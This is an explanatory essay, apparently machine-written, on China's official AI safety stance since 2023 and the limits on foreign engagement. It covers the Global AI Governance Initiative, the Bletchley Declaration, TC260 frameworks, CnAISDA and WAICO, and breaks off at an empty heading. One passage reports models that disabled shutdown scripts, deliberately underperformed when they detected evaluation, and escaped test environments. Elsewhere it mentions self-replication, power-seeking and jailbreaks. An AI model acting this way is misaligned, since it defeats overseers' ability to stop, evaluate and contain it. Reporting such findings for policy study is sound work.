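# The Chinese government's stance on AI safety and the room it leaves for foreign engagement

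## What China has said and signed on AI safety since 2023

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm through accidents, misuse, or loss of control, which means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system. Most of the worry is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. China is the United States' main rival in building these models, so its government's view of the danger matters to anyone who hopes to reduce it.

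Sheehan (2024) writes in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, a survey for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that until recently it was unclear whether Chinese scientists or policymakers shared the Western concern about extreme risks from AI. In October 2023, Xi Jinping, China's president and Communist Party leader, announced a set of principles on AI. China signed an international declaration on frontier AI two weeks later and published a thirteen-point action plan in July 2025. Party documents have also addressed AI safety, and Chinese and American officials have held talks on it.

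Foreign governments, researchers, charities and companies that want to work with Chinese counterparts on AI safety disagree about how to interpret what China has said and signed since 2023. They quote the same few texts, but some see an opening for cooperation and others see limits on it.

### Who speaks for China

No single office runs China's AI policy. The fullest public account of who does what is Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, written after Xi and President Trump met in May 2026, though he warns that parts of it are informed speculation. He says real power lies with the Party, whose commissions stand above the ministries. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs runs AI diplomacy, and the head of its arms control department holds the title of coordinator for AI affairs. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has led the writing and enforcement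 of the country's binding AI rules. The Ministry of Science and Technology wrote early AI plans and ethical principles, and now advises the leadership on where the technology is heading. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, apparently got the job of coordinating AI policy across government after ChatGPT appeared, though nobody announced this. The industry ministry handles industrial uses and much of the technical work behind the regulations, and the Ministry of Commerce handles export controls.

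The police, the intelligence service and the army also have a stake, according to the Asia Society's 2026 analysis *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. It finds that Beijing still has no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier AI risk, and that no American institution is clearly responsible for doing so either.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", and only context distinguishes them. Sheehan points out that official talk of AI *anquan* can therefore refer to the extreme risks that "AI safety" suggests in English, the cybersecurity of models, or control of politically sensitive content.

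The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", and the English title of China's draft national standard for generative AI would probably mislead a reader about what the draft covers. The Chinese title uses *anquan* twice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translates the first as part of "cybersecurity" and the second as "safety", giving the title *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. CSET says the draft deals mainly with content that the Communist Party finds objectionable, including pornography, defamation and criticism of the Party's monopoly on power.

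The government's own translations are no more consistent. *Contribution by China* (2025), which China sent to a United Nations commission in November 2025, contains its main AI governance texts in Chinese and English. The 2023 principles and the 2025 plan each list four qualities that AI ought to have, using the same four Chinese terms. The first is translated as "secure" in the 2023 principles and "safety" in the 2025 plan. Only the translation of this phrase changed, but a foreigner comparing the English versions could easily conclude that Beijing had moved from security to safety. Even within the 2025 plan, *anquan* is translated as "security" in the point on technical standards and as "safety" two points later.

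### The Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023

Xi announced the Initiative on 18 October 2023 in a speech at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a meeting of countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. Within days, China's ambassador to the UN asked the Secretary-General to circulate it as a General Assembly document (Zhang, 2023, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*). The Initiative is a statement of principles with no signatories. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's English version, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), has a preamble and eleven proposals.

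The preamble warns of "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges". In the fifth proposal, the most important for safety, China calls for a system of testing and assessment based on risk levels, with different rules for different tiers and categories of AI. It also asks "R&D entities", meaning whoever builds the systems, to make AI more explainable and predictable and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The clause on human control sets no threshold at which a developer would have to stop and names no one to check compliance.

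The proposal directly before it is very different. It calls for every state, regardless of size or form of government, to have "equal rights to develop and use AI". China opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI, and disrupting the supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The Chinese original is sharper because it describes both the obstruction and the disruption as malicious, a word missing from the English version. The same proposal also calls for sharing AI knowledge and making the technology available on open-source terms.

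The supply-chain language was obviously aimed at US export controls. On 17 October, the day before Xi's speech, the US Department of Commerce had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China (Henshall 2023, *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*). Those rules updated controls from a year earlier, and China had complained before the update. In July 2023, the same ambassador, Zhang, told the Security Council that "a certain developed country" was building "exclusive small clubs" to obstruct others' technology (Zhang 2023, *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*). He also said in that speech that people must keep the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments", and that AI must not turn into "a runaway wild horse".

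Sheehan traces the human-control wording back further, to ethical norms that an expert committee of the science ministry issued in September 2021. Those norms were soft law from one ministry, and Xi's announcement gave the phrase the backing of the top leadership. The Foreign Ministry did not stress it that day, however. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), the spokesperson's list of core components included risk-level testing, the objection to exclusive groups, a UN institution and help for developing countries, but not human control.

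The remaining proposals concern respect for other countries' sovereignty and laws, misuse by terrorists and criminals, restraint in military AI, privacy, discrimination and ethics review.

### The Bletchley Declaration, November 2023

Two weeks later, Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Former prime minister Liz Truss criticised the decision to invite China, and her successor, Rishi Sunak, replied that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. Sheehan reports that Chinese leaders believed they had been invited at the last minute. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology and former AI researcher, who spoke at the opening session alongside the US commerce secretary.

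On the first day of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, 28 countries, including China, and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration. The official text, the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), lists the countries represented but has no personal signatures. China's assent is usually associated with Wu, who led its delegation. Chinese state media reported the agreement under the headline *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* (Global Times, 2023). At the Paris AI summit in 2025, former vice foreign minister Fu Ying still cited both the signature and the Initiative as part of China's record (*Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance*).

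The Bletchley Declaration comes closer to the Western vocabulary of AI safety than any other text China has signed. It defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones, along with some specialised systems that could cause comparable harm. It says that substantial risks may come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It expresses particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and sees a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". It does not use the exact phrase "loss of control", but British ministers did a week later, when they told the House of Lords that this was one of the dangers attendees had found particularly pressing (UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

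The declaration is not binding, and its verbs are "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage". Governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies in response, "collaborating as appropriate" and allowing for differences in national circumstances and law. Sheehan also says that signing placed no new requirements on anybody.

On the second day, a smaller group that did not include China went further. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records a plan for governments and AI companies to test the next generation of models together, before and after release, for national security and other risks. It lists ten countries, the European Union and ten Western companies. The plan was also a statement of intent, but it was closer to a working arrangement than anything in the declaration.

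Wu and his colleagues used the summit to promote the Initiative. According to *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, they called for cooperation on AI safety, equal weight for development and security, and a larger voice for developing countries. Wu also defended the open release of AI models and said that all nations have the right to develop and use the technology, which an American analyst quoted by Henshall took as an allusion to the chip restrictions.

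### The Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025

China issued its next general statement at the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai. The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) has a section on AI safety that begins with data security and privacy, then covers risk-level testing, hacking, disinformation and terrorist misuse. China released a longer text at the same conference on 26 July 2025, which the Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published in full as the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025).

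Safety is the tenth of its thirteen points. The main requests in it are these:

- timely risk assessment, with preventive measures to match, leading to a "widely recognized safety governance framework"
- a system for testing and evaluating AI risks, with tiered management
- information sharing and emergency response for safety risks and threats
- tighter standards for data security and personal information, including in the collection of training data
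- more research spending, secure development standards, and AI that is easier to interpret
- ways to trace AI services, so as to prevent misuse
- open platforms for sharing best practice across borders

The item on information sharing is a little more concrete in Chinese, where it refers to building mechanisms for sharing threat information and handling emergencies.

Point ten is the plan's longest, but it takes up only about 160 of the roughly 1,600 English words. Other points mention safety briefly. China wants international standards bodies to speed up work on technical standards in security, industry and ethics, public bodies to regularly assess the safety of their own AI systems, and open-source communities to follow technical safety guidelines. In the point on helping developing countries, it proposes platforms through which countries would recognise each other's safety assessments,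 which might be the part of the plan that most interests a foreign testing organisation.

The rest of the plan is about development: spreading AI through industry, building data centres and power supply, opening up source code and data, saving energy, and training people in poorer countries. *China's vision for global AI governance*, a commentary from CISS at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes the plan as focused on capacity building, technical exchanges, standards, talent and dialogue.

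The plan lists "controllability" among its general aims, but it has no equivalent of the 2023 clause about keeping AI under human control and doesn't mention systems escaping that control. Four months later, the Chinese government submitted the Initiative and the plan together to the UN commission, so the omission doesn't show that China had dropped the idea.

### The three texts side by side

| | Initiative (2023) | Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Action Plan (2025) |
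|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Unpredictable risks, loss of human control, terrorist and criminal misuse, disinformation and political interference, military use, privacy, bias | Misuse and "issues of control" in frontier models, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology; disinformation, bias, privacy | "Unprecedented risks" in general, misuse, data security, privacy, bias, energy use |
| Who should make rules | National governments, with a possible new institution under the UN | National governments, working through existing forums and further AI safety summits | The UN as "main channel", with a new scientific panel and a global dialogue; international standards bodies for technical standards |
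| Who should take part | Governments, international organisations, companies, research institutes, civil organisations, individuals | Nations, international forums, companies, civil society, academia | Much the same list as in 2023, with specific invitations to AI companies, think tanks and researchers |

The Bletchley Declaration is the only text China has endorsed that singles out the most capable models, and the only one that mentions biotechnology. In its own two texts, China discusses AI in general and promotes rule-making through the UN, where developing countries are the majority. The Bletchley Declaration does not mention a UN rule-making body.

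All three texts include a role for private actors. The Action Plan describes that role most specifically. In it, China encourages AI companies from different countries to cooperate on safety "in specific domains and scenarios", and encourages think tanks to set up platforms where researchers, developers and regulators can stay in touch. None of the texts names a Chinese office that a foreign laboratory or charity should approach.

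## The case that the official stance opens doors

People who see an opening mostly accept that the diplomatic texts do not identify a particular office to approach. They argue that once the Party leadership puts AI safety into its documents, Chinese officials and academics have permission to work on it. Some then set up institutes, standards groups and testing programmes, which gives foreigners people to talk to.

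The best-known analysts on this side, Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of Carnegie, ask for fairly little. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would reduce the risks for its own reasons and the two would share some of what they know about new threats and how to test for them. He thinks enforceable agreements are probably impossible now, but he doesn't think contact depends on trust. Americans can't just believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk "very seriously", but a dialogue often makes it obvious whether the other side has thought about it. Singer (2026) wrote in May that there would never be a good time for such diplomacy, but that 2026 was much better than 2024. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that has long warned of human extinction from AI, is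 hopeful enough to have compiled official Chinese statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

### What the Party has put in writing

The main Party and state texts since mid-2024 differ a lot in how directly they deal with loss of control.

| Date | Text | Wording on safety | Names loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Decision of the Third Plenum, a Central Committee meeting on reform | "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" | No |
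| April 2025 | Xi's remarks at a Politburo study session on AI | AI should be "safe, reliable and controllable" | No |
| September 2025 | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from a national standards committee | "trusted application, preventing loss of control" | Yes |
| October 2025 | Central Committee's proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–30) | Better AI laws, policies, application norms and ethical guidelines | No |
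| July 2026 | Xi's speech at the World AI Conference | AI should "always remain under human control" | By implication |
| September 2026 | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Shared guidelines for "catastrophic risks" from AI | Yes |

Until 2026 the most authoritative texts were also the vaguest. A Central Committee plenum asked for oversight of AI *anquan* and left others to work out what that covered. Zhuang Rongwen, head of the internet regulator, gave his interpretation a month later in an interview summarised in *AI Safety in China #17*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI. He promised standards for safety testing and emergency response, but the misuses he mentioned (leaks of personal information, fabricated information and violations of intellectual property) are not frontier risks.

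The standards committee, TC260, went further. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the committee said in its first framework, in September 2024, that nobody could rule out a future AI obtaining outside resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control. Version 2.0 added that a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence might come first.

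Xi's published remarks from April 2025 contain no warning about loss of control, but the Politburo may well have heard one. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 World AI Conference reports such a warning from Zheng Nanning, the scientist who had briefed the Politburo at its April session.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is the most explicit official text. In the preface, the committee says that AI is starting to accelerate its own progress through recursive self-improvement, and asks whether the technology will outpace people's ability to foresee and control it. A boxed passage describes models that disabled shutdown scripts and kept working, models that deliberately performed worse when they detected an evaluation, and models that broke out of test environments into real external systems. Western safety researchers would recognise all of these examples. The committee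 also calls for deeper cross-border exchanges, with a prominent role for WAICO, the intergovernmental AI organisation that China launched in July 2026.

TC260's wording is decent evidence that language from top leaders gives officials cover to discuss loss of control. In April 2025 Xi called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. TC260's 2026 principle on preventing loss of control lists the same three items in the same order, beside the line about human control from Xi's 2023 Initiative. The committee could therefore write about AI that refuses to shut down while repeating Xi almost word for word. This doesn't show that officials would have kept quiet otherwise, since TC260 had described runaway AI seven months before he made that call.

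On 16 November 2026 the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an article warning that after an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports Sheehan's assessment that no outlet of such authority had used stronger language on existential risk. The post adds that some readers may take the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that the article does not call for a slowdown.

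### CnAISDA and other places to knock

After the Bletchley summit, a growing number of countries set up AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test advanced models. The institutes formed an international network, initially without China. *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (DigiChina, 2025), published days before the Paris summit of February 2025, describes how China then gained what seemed to be the government's equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Scholars appear to have done much of the work of setting it up. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls its emergence a pivotal moment for the governance of frontier AI in China.

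CnAISDA is more a coalition than an institute. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* points out that the last word of its Chinese name means "network", not "association". The Chinese name also puts development before safety, while the English name puts safety first. Tsinghua University is the hub and supplies the address, phone number and many of the leading staff. Other members include the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry.

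Public accounts of CnAISDA give no budget or headcount, and its mandate looks limited. DigiChina interprets the launch as an attempt to join other countries' institutes in international discussions. The member organisations do the testing, and CnAISDA has no known power to make a company hand over a model. Its most visible domestic activity so far was hosting the World AI Conference's first plenary on AI safety, in July 2025, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned that AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials.

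This still has some value for foreign researchers. Those who want to compare tests for dangerous capabilities have a contact at Tsinghua, and the network behind that contact includes two organisations that evaluate AI systems.

Foreigners can also engage with China on AI safety outside CnAISDA. The World Internet Conference, a Chinese-backed international organisation, has a safety and governance programme led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University, according to the conference's *Leads of AI Safety and Governance Promotion Program* (2025). Alibaba is among the members taking part. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* records that China and Britain held their first official dialogue on AI in Beijing on 20 May 2025, with the head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department leading the Chinese side. Concordia AI also runs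 a safety forum at the World AI Conference, where the speakers in 2026 included the Canadian AI scientist Yoshua Bengio.

### What Track 2 dialogues have produced

Track 2 dialogue, between people who don't speak for their governments, is older than any of these institutions. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a conversation between Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, draws on seven years of one such dialogue on AI and national security, and covers shared concern about AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological risks. Sheehan wants non-official channels to handle the less sensitive exchanges and governments to handle the rest.

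The clearest product so far is a set of joint statements by scientists. At an International Dialogues on AI Safety meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers agreed on red lines that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking power, and deceiving its makers. Six months later, TC260's first framework described AI that copies itself and seeks power. The scientists may have influenced the committee, but both groups could just as easily have been reading the same research.

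Track 2 participants have also worked out practical proposals. On 24 September 2026, as Xi arrived in the United States, China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026) quoted two scholars from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. One of them, Sun Chenghao, wanted both governments to name the departments responsible, decide which incidents require notification, and hold regular discussions between officials and technical experts. He listed loss of control over AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) among the shared risks. Publication in a state newspaper suggests that Chinese scholars can safely discuss the subject with foreigners. We can't tell from the article whether officials were taking the scholars' advice or the scholars were explaining what officials had already decided.

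Foreign ideas can also reach China without meetings. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* argues that Chinese academics, journalists and corporate researchers read the international debate and bring ideas from it into regulation. If so, publishing good work openly may be one of the cheaper forms of foreign engagement.

### Whose control?

The main objection is that the Party cares about a different kind of safety. Lee (2026) says in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that the American debate weighs safety against speed, while the Chinese one mostly weighs control against speed. Her best evidence is an essay that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published in September 2026. Chen listed six categories of AI risk, starting with political security. He worried that hostile forces would use synthetic video and automated accounts to divide society,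 and that one convincing fake of a senior leader could set off unrest. His remedies included stronger Party leadership and tighter management of online information. Lee asks whose control Xi means when he says AI must stay under human control.

Framework 3.0 gives her some support. TC260 lists American-style export controls as an AI *anquan* risk, because "individual countries" could cut off supplies of chips and software. The same chapter treats the output of illegal information as a safety failure, which is a broad category in a country where criticism of the Party can be illegal. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) accepts that scientists on both sides are right to seek dialogue on catastrophic risks, but warns that the Party's political goals seriously constrain the Chinese scientists and companies involved.

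Lee also doubts that the people who worry about frontier risks have much authority compared with the security and industrial bureaucracies. Other observers agree. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI but made it a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) found that regulators focused on content and laboratories treated safety as a matter of compliance.

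The optimists have the stronger case about what *anquan* covers. Since 2024, the frameworks have covered frontier risks as well as political content and chip supplies. A passage about models that disable their own shutdown scripts can't plausibly be read as a euphemism for censorship. How much priority frontier risks get is a separate question, and Lee is probably right about their current priority.

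The optimists have two replies on priority. One is that the Party's obsession with control supports their case. Thorbecke (2026) argues in *The AI arms race has a new front* that officials have little incentive to let autonomous machines escape control if this would threaten the Party's own power. The other comes from Sheehan, who notes that regulators first built their system of model registration and testing to control online information, then used the same tools for labelling AI-generated content, for companion chatbots and now for agents. A government that already makes companies register and test their models could add a test for loss of control much faster than one starting from nothing.

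### Tests, standards and company promises

The official stance hasn't clearly produced binding rules yet. Carnegie Endowment (2025) says Framework 2.0 isn't binding but could preview technical standards and possibly regulations. Version 3.0 has the same status, though Wen Yuheng, a law scholar, called it a yardstick that regulators can hold companies to, in a broadcast interview that 华侨网 reprinted as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). National law has added little. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, the AI clause in the revised Cybersecurity Law creates no binding duties.

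The rules that come closest are the joint guidelines on AI agents that the internet regulator, the planning agency and the industry ministry issued on 8 May 2026. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes them as the first to treat agents as a subject of their own. The Straits Times reports that developers are to get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a risk. This mostly means an agent that deletes the wrong files or misspends money, but the ability to interrupt an agent would also help against worse failures.

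Standards are moving the same way. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that more than 200 organisations met in Shanghai to discuss 16 proposed national standards. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a report on AI agents that mainly covers data leaks, unauthorised tool use and cascading failures, and gives some attention to limits on autonomy. The report proposes eight new standards, on subjects such as security testing and collaboration between agents, and prioritises six of them for the next year or two. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark in February 2026. CAICT also runs safety assessments, but companies register by invitation, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* explains.

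Seventeen Chinese firms have also made voluntary safety commitments, according to an international report covered in *Experts examine AI's potential risks* (Xu, 2026). But for years most developers published little evidence of acting on such promises. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases from 2021 to September 2026, only 3.6% of which came with a safety report from the developer.

She also describes a recent change in how Chinese companies handle AI safety. Tencent released an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included outside evaluations of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek had outside assessors examine the risk of people losing control of V4 Pro. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking, and Zhipu carried out security reviews before releasing GLM 5.3 in stages. These steps are probably the best evidence for an opening, because they required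 some sacrifice from the companies and concern the right risks. They also create work that foreign evaluators know how to do, and The Straits Times reports that Chinese standards let developers commission third-party assessments.

Safety research is growing too. Concordia AI found that China's monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to a column in Jewish World Review. Concordia AI also monitors frontier models, with less encouraging results. In posts listed in its *AI Safety in China*, it reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated, and in August that its risk indices had risen severalfold.

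A new law could make some of the voluntary work mandatory. Thorbecke reports that Chinese officials intend to legislate for every stage of an AI system's life. She also quotes Wang Ruomeng, of the planning agency, as saying that no single company, industry or country can deal with AI safety alone.

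## The case that the official stance sets narrow limits

People who think the official stance sets narrow limits can accept much of the optimists' case. Chinese officials may well worry about dangerous AI and still prefer to discuss it in bodies they lead. They may also refuse any safety rule that keeps China behind the United States, and they could welcome other governments but not foreign charities.

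### WAICO and the forums China can shape

In Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang, who runs the government under Xi, proposed a global AI cooperation organisation, according to Digital Watch's *China issues action plan for global AI governance*. On 16 July 2026, also in Shanghai, foreign minister Wang Yi and representatives of other governments signed the agreement that founded WAICO.

Twenty-nine countries, including China, signed the World AI Cooperation Agreement at the signing ceremony, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Reports of 28, such as the one in Asia Times (2026), seem to count only China's partners. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, and Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists all eight, among them Vietnam, Iran, Georgia and Dominica.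 By November, when China became the first to ratify, the total was 38, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

The members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Serbia. Roytburg (2026) points out in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that no major Western democracies were among them at the launch. China is the only member that builds models close to the frontier.

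*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* summarises WAICO's charter. It was published by SESEC, a project that represents European standards bodies in China. Any state can join WAICO. A Council makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can set up working groups and admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers, but the summary includes no observer status for companies or charities.

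Safety is one of WAICO's aims but hardly features in its programme. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of former Soviet states, lists "safe, ethical, and trustworthy" AI among the objectives, alongside wider access to the technology. The main functions it lists are harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open source. The work priorities in SESEC's summary are training and capacity building, matching countries that want AI with those that can supply it, and helping the UN. The standards work could include safety, but nobody has announced a safety programme. Xi's own promises at the launch covered 5,000 training places, regional cooperation centres and an AI weather-warning system.

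On 17 July, the day Xi made these promises, the planning ministry published an international cooperation plan with the same emphasis. Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) says the plan covers eight areas and names five: data, computing power, open source, applications and digital skills. This summary mentions security only as a quality that the open-source community should have.

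Michael Caster, who works on China for the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, makes the most forceful case for limits, in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026). He thinks China is building parallel institutions to make state control of information look normal. WAICO can serve this purpose without replacing any existing body. It can train officials, set standards and build networks, and its members can then promote China's approach in more important forums. Two months before the launch, Basu (2026) similarly expected in *China’s Pivot on Global AI* that China would use WAICO to agree positions in advance and then take them to the UN.

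Some Chinese scholars are open about the strategy. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes Zhang Huibin, a law professor, who argues that countries adopting China's free models will naturally accept the standards and norms that come with them. He calls this "using technology to carry rules".

China's record at the international AI summits gives the argument some support, because China accepted general principles on frontier risk but did not join other countries when they moved towards thresholds. After endorsing the Bletchley Declaration, it attended the ministers' session of the Seoul summit in May 2024 but did not join the statement there. In it, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work out thresholds at which the risks from a frontier model would become severe unless developers took precautions. Nine months later in Paris, China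 signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that put much more weight on access and development. The United States and Britain refused to sign it, and Britain complained that it contained too little about national security.

Three decisions are limited evidence for a theory. Leaders of a smaller, US-aligned group had issued their own declaration in Seoul the day before the ministers met, which may have put Beijing off. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies made safety commitments that, AI Frontiers notes, closely mirror those developers from around the world had made in Seoul. A Chinese industry alliance published the Chinese commitments, and CnAISDA later took them over, though DeepSeek was missing from the second round. This suggests that Beijing cares more about where a commitment comes from than what it contains.

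If so, WAICO could become a good place for safety work because China leads it. Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, cites studies that found some leading Chinese models easier to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards) than comparable Western ones. She thinks WAICO could make AI safer worldwide if it encouraged more rigorous testing, since its members will be running many of these models. The official chair's statement from the Shanghai conference backs WAICO and calls for countries to strengthen safeguards for frontier models, according to MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026). Before the launch, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that WAICO would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance.

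That hasn't happened so far. WAICO is still preparing to operate, and few of its members could evaluate a frontier model themselves. It could probably do useful work on the safety of models that developing countries deploy. But it lacks the countries with the most to contribute to comparing tests of the most dangerous capabilities, unless they attend as observers. The main development to watch for is the creation of a safety working group.

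### Safety and the right to catch up

Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that China's government says it takes AI safety seriously but has objected to measures that could stop it from catching up. The clause against "exclusive groups" in the 2023 Initiative expressed the same objection.

The worry comes from China's shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result, according to Cheung and Wang. Chinese models have done much better than this implies. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked in the top three on one index in August. But China still has good reason to distrust a rule that freezes the size of training runs, because the United States would stay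 in the lead. A slowdown that applied to everyone could have the same effect if the United States kept its stock of chips.

Many Chinese commentators see American safety proposals and American chip policy as parts of one plan, because US export controls already target China directly. From 2019, Washington had the Netherlands withhold its most advanced chipmaking machines from China, and in October 2022 it banned sales of Nvidia's best AI chips there. Asia Times quotes a columnist, Chen Xia, who expected the September 2026 talks to produce "toothless" clauses on risk while Washington refused to move on chips. He also accused the United States of seeking global rules that would lock other nations into permanent disadvantage.

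American advocates of safety sometimes make this suspicion seem plausible. In a 12 September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown but also wrote that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world.

Governments friendly to China have made the same complaint. Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, told the UN Security Council later that month that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this as thinly veiled criticism of the chip controls, or of rules that would favour a few top models over open source. The statement also fits Basu's prediction of coordinated positions, though Pakistan has its own reasons to want the technology.

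The dispute over distillation has made matters worse. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is much cheaper than training it from scratch. On 8 September 2026 three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The six included DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. China called the accusation groundless.

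This is particularly awkward for foreign evaluators. Optimists get some of their best evidence from the recent safety work of companies including DeepSeek and Moonshot, but an American organisation that helps those two now has to explain why it is working with firms its own government accuses of theft. Thorough testing can also look a lot like distillation to the company that owns the model, because an evaluator may send the model thousands of difficult questions and store the answers.

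On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened the chip restrictions again. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, says that the new measures also cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. The best Nvidia chip China can buy under licence is the second-tier H200. On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI talks, said that keeping the lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Chinese officials could cite his remark as clear evidence that Washington sees American superiority as a safety measure.

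Those who still expect cooperation answer that rivals can work together on dangers they share. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua says in Lim and Kok's article that a channel for warning each other of AI incidents would not require strategic trust; both countries would only have to admit they are vulnerable. Events since September fit his view fairly well. China proposed its own new export controls in October while the two governments were making progress on such a channel, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026). Three days after the November chip restrictions, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and, by Bessent's account, agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

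Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes in DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2026 conference that when Chinese models lagged, decision makers treated the safety of foundation models (the large general-purpose systems on which other products run) as a distant concern. Now that the models are close to the frontier, she says, China needs to show foreign customers and governments that it shares their worries. On her account, the right to catch up matters less as Chinese models improve. Lu isn't sure whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic, or whether action will follow.

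The reply works for some kinds of cooperation and not others. Sending a warning about a runaway agent or a new way to attack power grids does little to weaken the sender's position in the race. A cap on training would weaken it a great deal, and the people who see limits seem right about this case because Beijing is unlikely to discuss a cap seriously while Washington keeps tightening chip controls.

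### What the law asks of private outsiders

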